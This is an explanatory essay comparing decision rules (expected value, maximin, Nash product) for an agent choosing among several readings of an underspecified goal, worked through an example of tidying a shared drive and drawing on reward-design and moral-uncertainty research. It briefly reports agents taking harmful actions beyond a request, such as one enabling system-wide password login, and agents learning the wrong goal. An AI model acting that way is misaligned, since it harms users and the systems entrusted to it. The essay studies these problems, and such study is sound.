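# Choosing among rival readings of an underspecified goal: maximin, Nash products and expected value

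## What does it mean for a goal to have several readings?

An underspecified goal is an instruction or objective that fits several different aims, without enough information to settle which one its author had in mind. People mostly work this out from context or by asking, but an artificial agent, a program that takes actions as well as producing text, may have to act before it can do either. If the agent considers several interpretations and assigns a probability to each, decision theory offers more than one rule for choosing an action. The agent can take the action with the best average result, weighting each interpretation by its probability. It can use maximin, which compares actions by their results under their worst interpretations and picks the action with the best of these. Or it can treat the interpretations as parties striking a deal and take the action with the largest product of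 gains, a rule from the theory of bargaining that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950.

Each rule can lead to a different action even when the request is ordinary, as in the example below, where someone asks an assistant to tidy a shared drive.

### Requests that leave things out

A reading of a goal is one candidate interpretation of it. Some goals have several readings because a word has several senses, as "clear the table" does in a restaurant and in a database. More often the words are plain but the surrounding information is missing. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity in the language from underspecification, where the available information does not single out one interpretation. Whether a request is underspecified can depend on where someone makes it, so "Delete the old version" may be clear in a folder with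 two drafts but unclear in one with nine.

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, measured what people leave out of their questions. They collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, a system that searches the literature over many steps and writes a report with citations. In 203 cases the researcher rewrote the question after seeing an answer, and in 176 of those the rewrite added information that the first attempt lacked. The added information included the scope (a period, a place, a population) in 45% of the 176, the proper technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%. Three researchers is a small sample.

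Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from benchmark questions and gave them to three research agents. The answers covered less of what the full question required, but their citations were about as reliable as before. The agents mostly showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. Their search terms relied less on the user's words and more on terms with no visible source, which Wen and colleagues attribute to what the models had learned in training. So the agents settled on one reading without weighing the others, and the user got a well-sourced answer to a somewhat different question.

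A wrong guess costs more when the agent can change files and accounts. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, built 263 pairs of tasks. One version of each task is fit to carry out, and the other contains a single change that should make the agent stop or ask. On the pairs where the change made the requested action ambiguous, the best of seventeen models handled both versions correctly 53.3% of the time. (An agent that acts at random cannot expect more than 25%.)

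Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, argue that careful wording cannot close the gap entirely, because a full specification would have to list every constraint and expectation that applies to the task. In one case, an agent asked to set up a restricted account for remote login turned on password login for the whole system. The paper's method produced harmful behaviour from Claude 4.5 Haiku in up to 72.5% of the operating-system scenarios, but it searches for innocent wordings that lead to harm, so the figure does not estimate how often everyday requests do.

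### Rewards that training cannot tell apart

Even a goal written as an exact formula may not match what the designer intended. In reinforcement learning, the designer supplies a reward function, which scores states or actions. Training then searches for a policy, a rule that tells the agent what to do in each situation it may meet, that earns as much total reward over time as possible. An error in the reward function shows up in training only if training includes a situation where the error matters.

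In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues imagine an engineer, Alice, whose robot must cross grass and dirt to reach a target. Her reward function favours arriving quickly and staying off the grass. None of her training maps contains lava, so she never thinks to penalise it, and the robot later drives into some. A function identical to hers except for a heavy penalty on lava would produce the same behaviour on every map she considered, so those maps provide no evidence for the function she wrote over the one she would have wanted.

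Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore treat the written reward as an observation about what the designer wants, and compute how probable each candidate reward function is in light of it. In their approximation,

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ) / Z(w).

Here w is a candidate's list of weights on features such as grass or dirt, P(w) is its prior probability, and φ counts how much of each feature the robot meets when it follows the written reward in training. β represents the designer's competence, and Z(w) corrects for candidates that would give any behaviour a high score. A candidate gains probability if the behaviour Alice saw and accepted would score well under it. Lava never appears in training, so the lava weight is multiplied by zero, and candidates that differ only about lava keep the same relative probabilities they started with.

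Even with a correct reward function, an agent can learn the wrong goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a game-playing agent that was rewarded if and only if it collected a coin, which was usually at the end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end anyway. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) states precisely when a training situation cannot correct such a mistake, which is when every policy that is optimal for the stand-in goal is also optimal for the true one. The paper's example is a mouse looking for cheese that normally lies in the top-left corner of a maze. As long as the cheese is there, "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" require the same moves. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment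 ambiguity.

Something other than the designer's wishes then decides which reading the agent learns. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of one colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then put them in mazes with two objects to choose from. Training on a red cross alone does not determine whether the goal is red objects or crosses. The 12 agents trained on a single object, each tested on 276 pairings of objects, tended to choose by shape rather than colour, in line with a bias that earlier researchers had found in this type of image-processing network. Another 96 agents were trained on two objects in turn. Across all 108 agents, the choices were fairly consistent. Giving each object a single score per agent predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairings held back for testing.

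Training left each of these maze agents with one set of preferences to act on, and none of them kept track of rival readings. The rules compared here need an agent more like the robot in *Inverse Reward Design*, which keeps a list of candidate readings, and a probability for each, in situations where they would lead to different actions.

### The formal problem

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) describes a very similar problem, in which a person is unsure which moral theory is true. Readings of a goal can replace the moral theories with almost no other change.

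The agent has a set of options, and an option a may be a single action or a whole policy. Each reading i is a function vᵢ that gives every outcome a value. If the agent is unsure what an option will lead to, vᵢ(a) is the average value that reading i gives to the possible outcomes. This average already accounts for uncertainty about facts, such as whether anyone will ever need a particular file, so the remaining uncertainty is about which reading is right. The agent's credence in a reading, pᵢ, is the probability it gives to that reading being the intended one. The credences add up to one, which assumes that the intended reading is on the list. This assumption matters, since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not expect their method to perform well unless the candidates include at least a reasonable approximation to the true reward.

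The baseline, b, is the outcome from which the agent measures gains and losses. Bargaining theory calls it the disagreement point, meaning the outcome if the parties fail to agree. Moral theories don't actually negotiate, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat the baseline as a choice, with doing nothing as one natural candidate. The gain of an option under a reading is its value minus the baseline's value under the same reading: gᵢ(a) = vᵢ(a) − vᵢ(b).

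In these terms the rules are as follows.

- The expected value rule: choose the option with the largest credence-weighted average, Σ pᵢ vᵢ(a).
- Maximin: choose the option with the largest worst-case value, minᵢ vᵢ(a).
- The Nash product rule: among options with no negative gain, choose the one with the largest product of gains, each raised to the power of its credence, Π gᵢ(a)^pᵢ.

The baseline doesn't affect which option the expected value rule chooses, because it subtracts the same amount from every option's expected value. It can affect maximin's choice, because maximin compares values across readings and so depends on where each reading has its zero. Jessica Taylor's *Minimax as an approach to reduced impact AI* gives the status quo a value of zero under every candidate reading, so that values and gains are the same. The example below does this too. It also assumes that a gain of 5 means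 the same amount under each reading, which matters a good deal when some readings are extreme.

### Tidying the shared drive

*A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (2026) includes a test in which a user in a hurry tells an AI agent to "just clean up" some exported data. The auditors worried that the agent would guess at the criteria and delete too much. The example used here is slightly simpler. Someone tells an assistant to "tidy the shared drive" and then can't be reached.

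The assistant considers three readings: the person wants to free up space (credence 0.5), make files easy to find (0.4), or keep a complete record in good order (0.1). It can delete old files (D), sort everything into folders and delete duplicates (F), or only label the files (L). The baseline is doing nothing. The figures are invented, but they reflect the likely effects of each action. For example, deleting old files frees the most space, makes things slightly easier to find because there is less to search, and damages the record.

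| Option | Free up space (0.5) | Easy to find (0.4) | Complete record (0.1) | Expected value | Worst case | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D: delete old files | 10 | 5 | −4 | 6.6 | −4 | ruled out |
| F: folders, delete duplicates | 4 | 6 | 1 | 4.5 | 1 | about 4.10 |
| L: label files only | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.4 | 2 | about 2.35 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the expected value rule, the assistant deletes old files. The sum for D is 0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.1 × (−4) = 6.6, compared with 4.5 for F and 2.4 for L. At a credence of 0.1, the possible damage to the record lowers D's total by only 0.4.

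Under maximin the assistant only labels the files, because the worst cases are −4 for D, 1 for F and 2 for L. The comparison doesn't use credences or the larger gains that F offers under the two more probable readings.

The Nash product is highest for F. Deleting old files is excluded because it leaves the complete-record reading below the baseline, and no party to a negotiation would accept a deal that left it worse off than no deal. The product for F is 4^0.5 × 6^0.4 × 1^0.1, or about 2 × 2.05 × 1 = 4.10. The product for L is 2^0.5 × 3^0.4 × 2^0.1, or about 2.35. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum, Σ pᵢ log gᵢ(a), which ranks the options in the same order.

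A simpler policy is to act only on the most probable reading, which is roughly what the research agents did with their incomplete questions. Here that also means deleting old files. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss the equivalent policy for moral theories and note that its answer depends, awkwardly, on how one divides up the options. For example, "free up space" could be split into two near-identical readings, one about saving storage fees and one about staying under a quota, each with credence 0.25 and the same gains as before. "Easy to find" would then be the most probable reading, and the assistant would switch to sorting folders even though the request hasn't changed. None of the rules in the table has this problem. In the weighted average, the two halves add up to the original term, a duplicate doesn't change the worst case, and in the Nash product g^0.25 × g^0.25 = g^0.5.

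A lottery is an option that picks among other options at random with stated probabilities. Tossing a fair coin between F and L gives expected gains of 3, 4.5 and 1.5. The calculations above do not include lotteries. A Pareto improvement is a change that is better under at least one reading and worse under none. Going from doing nothing to F is a Pareto improvement, but going from L to F is not, because the gain under the complete-record reading falls by 1. If the assistant could label the files and also add an index, for gains of 2, 4 and 2, that would be a Pareto improvement on L.

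A 2024 exchange on the forum LessWrong contained most of this comparison. In *The Pointer Resolution Problem*, Jozdien (2024) worried that a target set inside an AI system's own concepts could generalise in several ways as the system learned more. One reader asked whether the system could apply maximin to all possible reinterpretations of the target. Another suggested maximising the sum of the logarithms instead, because the system would then keep making Pareto improvements, whereas maximin often leaves it indifferent to them. This sum is equivalent to the Nash product with equal credences if each target is measured from its baseline. The second commenter also allowed other functions, so long as returns diminish sharply enough. If returns don't diminish at all, the formula becomes the expected value rule with equal credences. The commenter doubted that any of this would be practical, since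 the readings might multiply too fast to track.

### Readings are not people

At most one reading of a goal is the intended one, so choosing among readings differs from bargaining among three colleagues with different wishes for the drive. If the columns of the table belonged to three colleagues, deleting old files would give one of them 10, give another 5 and take 4 from the third, all at the same time, and the third would have a grievance. With readings, these effects don't occur together. If the person who made the request wanted space, deleting old files is worth 10 and nobody suffers the loss of 4. If the person wanted a complete record, the loss is real and nobody gains the 10 or the 5. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make the same point about their own model, in which the players are theories and the bargaining is only a metaphor. It is therefore not obvious whether arguments about fairness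 between people carry over to readings.

Someone might want both some space and some order. That wish is a further reading, with its own column and its own credence, and it may well favour F for reasons unrelated to compromise under uncertainty. A reading can also concern the interests of real people. If the request meant "do what is best for the team", the assistant has to weigh the members' interests against each other to work out the value of each option under that reading, before it applies any of the three rules.

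## Why not maximise the expected value?

Averaging is the standard way to handle uncertainty about facts, and the simplest argument for the expected value rule is that uncertainty about meaning needs no special treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates the rule with a case by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, has three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill can't tell which is which. If a cure is worth 100, relief 90 and death −100, then B and C each have an expected value of 0 and A has 90. The rule can therefore be quite cautious, since it favours A even though A is certain not to be the best drug.

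The calculation would be the same if Jill knew exactly what each drug did but was unsure how to read a smudged instruction. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord argue for averaging across moral theories whenever possible. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) prefer a different rule and find the analogy with factual uncertainty incomplete. Their main worry is that rival moral theories may have no shared scale like dollars at a casino or points in a football match.

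### Consistency across lotteries

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) lists four axioms of expected utility theory. Completeness requires an agent to compare every pair of lotteries, and Transitivity requires its rankings to form a consistent order. Continuity requires that a small enough chance of something worse never overturns a preference. Independence requires that mixing the same chance of a third lottery into two others leaves their order unchanged. If an agent's rankings satisfy all four axioms, it acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some numerical utility.

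Maximin and the Nash product both violate Independence, as a variation on the shared drive example shows. Suppose the assistant has to submit the job to a queue with a plan attached. There is a 50% chance that the IT department takes the job and archives everything, which gives gains of 0, 0 and 10 under the three readings (free up space, easy to find, complete record). Otherwise the job comes back and the assistant carries out its plan. If the assistant submits nothing, the drive stays as it is.

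| Plan attached | Expected gains | Expected value | Worst case | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete old files | 5, 2.5, 3 | 3.8 | 2.5 | about 3.60 |
| Folders, delete duplicates | 2, 3, 5.5 | 2.75 | 2 | about 2.60 |
| Label files only | 1, 1.5, 6 | 1.7 | 1 | about 1.41 |

All three rules now favour a plan to delete old files. If the job does come back, the assistant faces the original choice again. Nobody has learned anything new about the request, yet maximin then favours labels and the Nash product favours folders, while only the expected value rule still favours deletion. An assistant using either of the other two rules could bind itself to its first plan, but it would then delete files when its own rule favours something else.

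### Harsanyi's theorem

A stronger argument comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, asked how the good of a group depends on the good of its members. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the result for a fixed, finite group and lotteries over a finite set of outcomes. It has three premises:

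- The overall ranking of lotteries satisfies the expected-utility axioms.
- Each member's ranking of lotteries satisfies them too.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for every member, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for some member, it is better overall. This is the ex ante Pareto condition, "ex ante" meaning before anyone knows how the lottery turns out.

A weighted sum of the members' utilities, V = Σ wᵢuᵢ with every weight positive, therefore represents the overall ranking. Mongin (1994) uses a weaker premise that covers only cases where every member is indifferent. A weighted sum still represents the ranking, but the weights need not be positive.

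Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain where the addition comes from. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. In one lottery, a coin toss decides whether both get their preferred fruit or both get coconuts. In another, exactly one of them gets the preferred fruit, the other gets a coconut, and the coin decides who is lucky. Ann has a half chance of an apple either way, and Bob has a half chance of a strawberry, so by the Pareto condition the lotteries are equally good overall. The expected-utility axioms turn this into

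½V(both) + ½V(neither) = ½V(Ann only) + ½V(Bob only).

Setting V(neither) to zero leaves V(both) = V(Ann only) + V(Bob only).

Riedener (2015), in *Maximising Expected Value Under Axiological Uncertainty*, proves a closely related theorem with theories of moral value in place of people. The theorem can also be applied to readings of a goal. If the ranking under each reading and the agent's overall ranking all satisfy the axioms, and the agent respects the Pareto condition, then it must maximise some weighted sum over the readings.

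The theorem leaves the weights open, so this is not yet the expected value rule. Multiplying a utility function by ten doesn't change the ranking it represents, so a large weight can reflect a high credence, a large unit or both. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) likewise notes that the theorem can't guarantee people equal weights unless the scale of each person's utility is already meaningful. In *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty* (Riedener, 2020), the overall ranking defines how the theories' scales compare. This works for an agent that already has such a ranking, but it doesn't tell a designer how to construct one.

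The argument also depends heavily on its premises. The Nash product satisfies the Pareto condition whenever all gains are positive, so someone who rejects Independence can accept Pareto improvements without averaging. Riedener thinks Completeness is the most doubtful axiom, since some theories imply that certain options are incomparable. An agent with any credence in such a theory arguably can't have a complete ranking. Small failures of the Pareto condition seem less serious, because *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that they leave a rule close to a weighted sum.

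### Many reward functions become one

Averaging has a consequence that looks odd in an agent designed to keep track of its doubts. Suppose reading i is a reward function rᵢ, and a policy leads through states s₁, s₂ and so on. The expected value rule scores the policy by working out its expected total reward under each reading, multiplying by the credence and adding up. Since all of these steps are sums, their order makes no difference:

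Σᵢ pᵢ E[Σₜ rᵢ(sₜ)] = E[Σₜ Σᵢ pᵢrᵢ(sₜ)] = E[Σₜ r̄(sₜ)], where r̄ = Σᵢ pᵢrᵢ.

The last expression is the score of an agent with a single reward function, r̄. Suppose the robot that meets lava for the first time has credence 0.9 that lava is harmless and 0.1 that crossing a square of it carries a penalty of 20. The mean penalty is 2. If a shortcut over one square of lava saves three steps, each with a penalty of 1, the robot takes it, exactly as it would if Alice had told it that the penalty for lava was 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out this equivalence in an appendix. They object that planning with the mean ignores the uncertainty they had worked to compute, so they had their robot plan for the worst of a sample of reward functions.

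"Ignores" is a little strong, because the robot's doubt does affect the mean. If there were a 10% chance of a cost of 1,000, the mean would be 100 and the robot would go round. But the mean leaves out the spread, so a certain cost of 2 counts the same as a 10% chance of a cost of 20. The equivalence also assumes that the robot can't learn more about the reward before it acts, and that each reading values a gamble at its average. If a reading is risk-averse, *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty* shows that averaging over whole gambles and averaging outcome by outcome recommend different decisions.

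### All or nothing

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong gives an example where averaging over readings looks reckless. A robot can stand on a left, centre or right square. It has 50.1% credence in a reading that rewards it 1 for each turn on the left, and 49.9% in one that rewards it 1 for each turn on the right. The expected reward per turn is 0.501 on the left and 0.499 on the right, so the robot goes left and stays there for good.

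Armstrong argues that the robot is right, although this looks like a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimises for it. Suppose one person cares only about the left square and another only about the right, and neither knows yet which reading will be more probable. Both should prefer that the robot serve the more probable reading completely, because each then has an even chance of getting every turn. If the robot alternates, each gets less than half the turns, because crossing the centre wastes some.

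The argument assumes that each reading is equally likely to end up with the highest credence. As Armstrong acknowledges, this fails if the intended reading is complicated and the learning method favours simple ones. The argument also assumes that each extra turn is worth the same. Suppose the robot has N turns to divide, ignoring travel, and x turns are worth f(x) under the reading they serve. To maximise Σ pᵢf(xᵢ), where pᵢ is its credence in reading i, it should give each turn to the reading with the largest pᵢf′(xᵢ). When f(x) = x, the slope f′ is always 1, so the reading with the higher credence gets every turn. When f(x) = log x, the slope is 1/x, and the best division is xᵢ = pᵢN, or 501 turns on the left and 499 on the right out of 1,000.

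If every reading has logarithmic returns, maximising expected value gives each reading a share equal to its credence. Kaczmarek and colleagues find such shares intuitive for a donor torn between two charities, though they don't derive them from diminishing returns. The expected value, Σ pᵢ log xᵢ, is the logarithm of the Nash product if the baseline is zero turns for each reading. In cases like this, an agent that maximises the Nash product acts like one that maximises expected value and treats every reading as having logarithmic returns.

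Much weaker diminishing returns are enough to stop the robot from staying on one square. In Armstrong's example, a further turn on one side is worth 1/(log n + 1) after n turns there. This value declines very slowly, yet the robot keeps returning to both sides however unequal its credences. Even with constant returns, the robot can compromise if one option serves both readings. A square worth 0.7 under the first reading and 0.5 under the second has a mean of about 0.60, which beats 0.501. Armstrong suspects that people fear all-or-nothing choices because they know their own values have diminishing returns, which the reward functions in such examples leave out.

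### Can the average absorb every reason for caution?

Armstrong's other argument concerns rules based on a minimum. Suppose one of a thousand features of the world is essential, so that losing it destroys all value, and the agent has no idea which. An agent that averages treats losing any one feature as losing a thousandth of the total value, while a maximin agent treats every feature as essential. If one feature is already gone, the maximin agent would give up nearly everything else for a tiny chance of restoring it.

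Armstrong replies that any good reason for using the minimum is information, which the agent should include in the average. If averaging leads to some problem, the designer should ask how bad it is and what would be worth giving up to avoid it, then add the answer to the readings or their credences. For example, an opponent who lays landmines to hit a particular vehicle will put them where they do most harm, so the driver should already give more credence to the bad layouts. Armstrong describes the argument as not fully proven. The designer also has the difficult task of quantifying the problem, and Armstrong allows that people might do this badly enough for a crude minimum to be safer in practice.

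In his reply, *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski points out that an average of several slightly wrong goals is also slightly wrong. Optimising hard for any one of them could be dangerous, so it's unclear why optimising hard for the average would be safe. Demski accepts that averaging gives an agent some reason to hedge, but thinks the reason is weak. A credence sets the rate at which the agent trades one reading's value for another's, but doesn't reserve a share of the resources for each reading.

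Suppose every reading scores options from 0 to 1 and the intended one has credence p. An option that scores 0 under the intended reading and 1 under all the others has an expected value of 1 − p. The agent can always get at least p by choosing an option that scores 1 under the intended reading. So only a credence above one half guarantees that the agent won't choose an option that scores 0 under the intended reading. Demski adds that this worst case is unlikely, since readings that fit the same evidence should overlap a good deal.

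Armstrong replied in the comments that the one-half threshold holds only if the value of the intended reading is roughly linear in resources. If that value falls steeply when something important disappears, even a modest credence in that reading will limit the damage. This seems right, but someone has to specify the steep fall in advance, and any reading with extreme losses gains influence in the same way, even if it is mistaken. By the end of the exchange, both agreed that including such information reduces the problem, but neither was sure that it eliminates the problem.

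They also agreed that the list has to contain the intended reading. A reading left off the list has zero credence, so it adds nothing to the average, and no evidence can raise its credence because updating only multiplies the starting probability. Armstrong hopes to avoid leaving out the intended reading by defining the intended goal as the output of a procedure that also generates the candidates. Demski doubts that people have an exact utility function to put on the list.

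An overlooked reading is not a direct argument for maximin or the Nash product, because both use the same incomplete list of readings as the expected value. Suppose a payroll program expects its files in their current folders, and the assistant hasn't considered that anyone might want them left there. Maximin does leave the files in place, but only because the option it picks, labelling them, happens not to move anything.

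### Do readings have claims?

If the candidates were people, fairness would be an obvious reason to depart from the average. Riedener discusses a fairness objection that Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve raise against the Pareto condition. Two people can either have 20 units of good each or toss a coin, with the winner getting 31 and the loser 10. The toss has an expected value of 20.5 for each person, so it is better by the Pareto condition. But an egalitarian may rank it lower because it is certain to end in inequality.

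Suppose we replace the two people with two readings, each with credence 0.5, and an option is worth 31 under one and 10 under the other. At most one of them is the intended reading, so there is no unequal outcome to object to. Riedener concludes that the egalitarian objection has no plausible counterpart for theories, and the same reasoning applies to readings, so Harsanyi's Pareto premise is easier to accept for readings than for people.

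An agent might still prefer a sure 20 because it dislikes risk. If it averages the square roots of the values, the sure option scores about 4.47 and the other about 4.37. Riedener notes that this kind of risk aversion satisfies the Pareto condition but violates Independence. The agent has to take the square root of the overall value that a reading gives an option. If it took the square root of each possible outcome's value instead, it could be certain of one reading and still reject a gamble that is better under that reading, which Riedener finds very implausible.

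Fairness to the readings is no reason to use maximin or the Nash product. When several people give an instruction together and mean different things by it, each of them has a real claim to fair treatment, but then the agent isn't looking for a single intended reading.

### Scales, credences and irreversible loss

The lack of a common scale remains a serious difficulty. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a flooding mine where blocking one shaft saves ten giraffes and blocking another saves twenty canaries. The agent gives equal credence to two views, one on which a canary counts as much as a giraffe and one on which it counts a quarter as much. If a giraffe is worth 1 on both views, as they assume, saving the canaries has the higher average, 12.5 against 10. If a canary is worth 1 on both views, saving the giraffes has the higher average, 25 against 20, even though each view ranks the options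 as before. *There is no such thing as expected moral choice-worthiness* (2023) goes further and argues that, on minimal definitions of a moral theory, the average across theories is undefined.

Readings of an everyday request are often easier to compare than reward functions inferred from behaviour. A person might pay for both storage space and tidy folders, whereas multiplying a reward function by ten doesn't change which behaviour is optimal.

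The credences may also be wrong. Armstrong's robot would move to the other square if its credences shifted by a fraction of a percentage point. Suppose well-founded credences would have been 10% for left and 90% for right. Then 1,000 turns on the left have an expected value of 100, compared with 900 on the right, while an even split gives 500 whatever the credences are (again ignoring travel). This gives a designer who knows the robot's credences are rough a reason to make it hedge, but it gives the robot no such reason, because any doubts it has about its credences average out into new credences. Demski similarly argues that a distribution someone can program won't match anyone's precise beliefs.

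An agent that makes repeated decisions can notice that its estimates run too high and correct them. Demski warns that this doesn't help with extreme cases, which the agent has rarely or never met, and irreversible losses are often extreme cases. In the original shared-drive example, averaging favours deletion as long as the harm to the complete record is below 25, and the assistant estimates it at 4. If that estimate is badly wrong, the assistant may find out only after the files are gone.

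## What does planning for the worst reading guarantee, and at what cost?

Under maximin, the assistant leaves the old files alone whether deleting them would reduce value under the complete-record reading by 4 or by 400, and whether its credence in that reading is 10% or 0.1%. This protects against bad estimates and bad credences, as long as the assistant knows under which readings an action would do harm. The rule comes from statistics, where the uncertainty was about facts rather than goals.

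### From unknown facts to unknown goals

Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, described a statistical decision as a game between an experimenter and Nature. Nature picks the true distribution of the data, and the experimenter picks a procedure and bears an expected loss, which Wald calls the risk. A minimax procedure minimizes the largest possible risk. With gains in place of losses, this is maximin. Wald considered minimax reasonable when prior probabilities don't exist or the experimenter doesn't know them. He conceded that Nature hardly wants to hurt anyone, but thought an experimenter might sensibly behave "as if Nature wanted to maximize the risk".

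Wald also showed that, under fairly weak conditions, a minimax procedure has the lowest average risk for some prior, which he calls least favourable. So a maximin agent acts like an expected-value agent with very pessimistic credences. In the shared-drive example, one such set of credences assigns probability 1 to the complete-record reading. If the credences in the other two readings stay in a ratio of 5 to 4, the expected value rule favours labels only when the credence in a complete record is above about 0.71, whereas the assistant's is 0.1.

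Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, offer a rule for agents that have some idea of the probabilities but no exact figures. They start from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People offered $100 for guessing the colour of a drawn ball don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the first urn. No single probability for the second urn fits these preferences, because red and black would each need a probability below one half. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people consider a whole set of probabilities and judge each bet by its lowest expected utility over that set.

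The assistant could do the same with its credences. Suppose it allows any credence from 0.1 to 0.4 in a complete record and splits the rest 5 to 4 as before. Every option does worst at 0.4, where deletion is worth 3.07, folders 3.33 and labels 2.27, so the assistant sorts the files into folders. This rule is the same as expected value if the assistant allows only one division of credence, and the same as maximin if it allows every possible division.

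Gilboa and Schmeidler derive their rule from axioms that include a weaker version of Independence. Under this version, mixing a third option into two others must preserve the ranking of the other two only if the third is worth the same whatever the facts turn out to be. Any other third option may act as a hedge, and mixing it in may change the ranking. In the queue example, the IT department's archive was a hedge because it was worth 10 under the one reading in which deletion does harm, so the weaker axiom permits the assistant to change its choice when the job comes back.

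Hedging also makes it useful to randomize. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives an example in which an agent with uncertain rewards repeatedly chooses between two actions. Its worst-case return is proportional to min(x, 1 − x), where x is the probability of the first action. This return is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest if it chooses by tossing a fair coin. Under maximin, Armstrong's robot would likewise divide its turns equally between left and right, even with credences of 99% and 1% in the two readings.

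### A guarantee relative to doing nothing

Jessica Taylor's minimax proposal applies the rule to the goals of a reduced-impact AI, a system meant to avoid making things worse by any standard its designers might have intended. The system has a set V of readings. The designer shifts each reading so that shutting down immediately has an expected value of zero, and the system then chooses the policy

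π* = argmax_π min_{v in V} E[v(X) | O, π].

X is the outcome and O is a body of observations that tells the system which world it is in. The guarantee takes only a few steps. Let s be the policy of shutting down, and suppose that the intended reading v* is in V. Then

E[v*(X) | O, π*] ≥ min_v E[v(X) | O, π*] ≥ min_v E[v(X) | O, s] = 0.

The first inequality holds because v* is one of the readings in the minimum, and the second because the system could have chosen s. So under the intended reading, the chosen policy is at least as good in expectation as shutting down, and the proof uses no credences. If v* isn't in V, the first inequality can fail and the system may do any amount of harm.

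The guarantee covers only averages, so a policy with an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 8 under the intended reading would satisfy it. The system also has to estimate the value of the status quo. Taylor considers this hard because that value depends, for example, on whether people would otherwise build a well-designed AI.

What the assistant has observed also matters. Suppose it picks a policy before it learns which of two equally likely offices it works in. In the first office, the policy gains 10 on the space reading and loses 4 on the record reading, and in the second it does the reverse. Both readings then have an expected gain of 3. But the staff of the first office already know where they are, so they expect the policy to lose 4 on the record reading. Taylor therefore wants the system to have all the information its designers have, but worries that nobody can write all of it down.

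A larger set is more likely to contain the intended reading. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward function that has a given correlation r with the written one. They measure the correlation over the situations that an existing reference policy visits. If the true reward is in this set, and the new policy stays within those situations, its improvement on the reference policy is at least

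r·m − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − m²).

Here m is the new policy's average written reward, in standard deviations above the reference policy's average, and χ² measures how far its behaviour departs from the reference. The improvement is in standard deviations of the true reward. For the reference policy, m and χ² are both zero, so its worst case is zero, as it is for shutting down in Taylor's proof. A policy with m = 1 and χ² = 2 is guaranteed a gain of at least 0.46 if r is 0.9. If r is 0.4, the bound is −0.52, so the policy could do worse than the reference.

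Nobody knows r in advance, so the researchers tried several values for each task and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 to 0.9. In five simulated tasks, including traffic control and pandemic policy, their method had better worst-case returns than an earlier one that penalises departures from the reference policy. A variant that considered only rewards built from known features did best when the worst case was also limited to those rewards. Its results declined when the test included features missing from its list, while those of the version that considered a broader set of rewards declined very little.

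### What the caution costs

If the set is broad, the system may find no acceptable action. If V contains both v and its negation −v, any policy that changes the expected value of v has a negative worst case. Taylor acknowledges that such a system might be unable to do anything except shut down. The same problem can arise without an exact negation. Suppose the assistant adds a fourth reading, on which the person wants the files left as they are. If labels have a gain of −1 under this reading and the other actions do worse, the assistant does nothing.

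Without a baseline, planning for the worst reading can fail to distinguish between policies. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) considers reward functions inferred from an expert's behaviour. If the size of these functions is not limited, the worst-case objective diverges for every policy, so all policies are equally bad and any of them counts as a solution.

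Taylor considered a variant that could get a paralysed system to act. It adds a main goal u with a small weight ε and maximises ε·E[u] + min_v E[v]. If shutting down is worth zero under u as well, the chosen policy must score at least zero, so its loss under any reading in V is at most ε times its gain under u. On the shared drive, if u is freeing up space, the assistant switches from labels to folders when ε passes 0.5 and to deletion when ε passes about 0.83. Taylor hoped that such a system would also behave more conservatively after a shutdown signal, but noted that if it had already lowered some values while pursuing u, it might try to raise them again before stopping.

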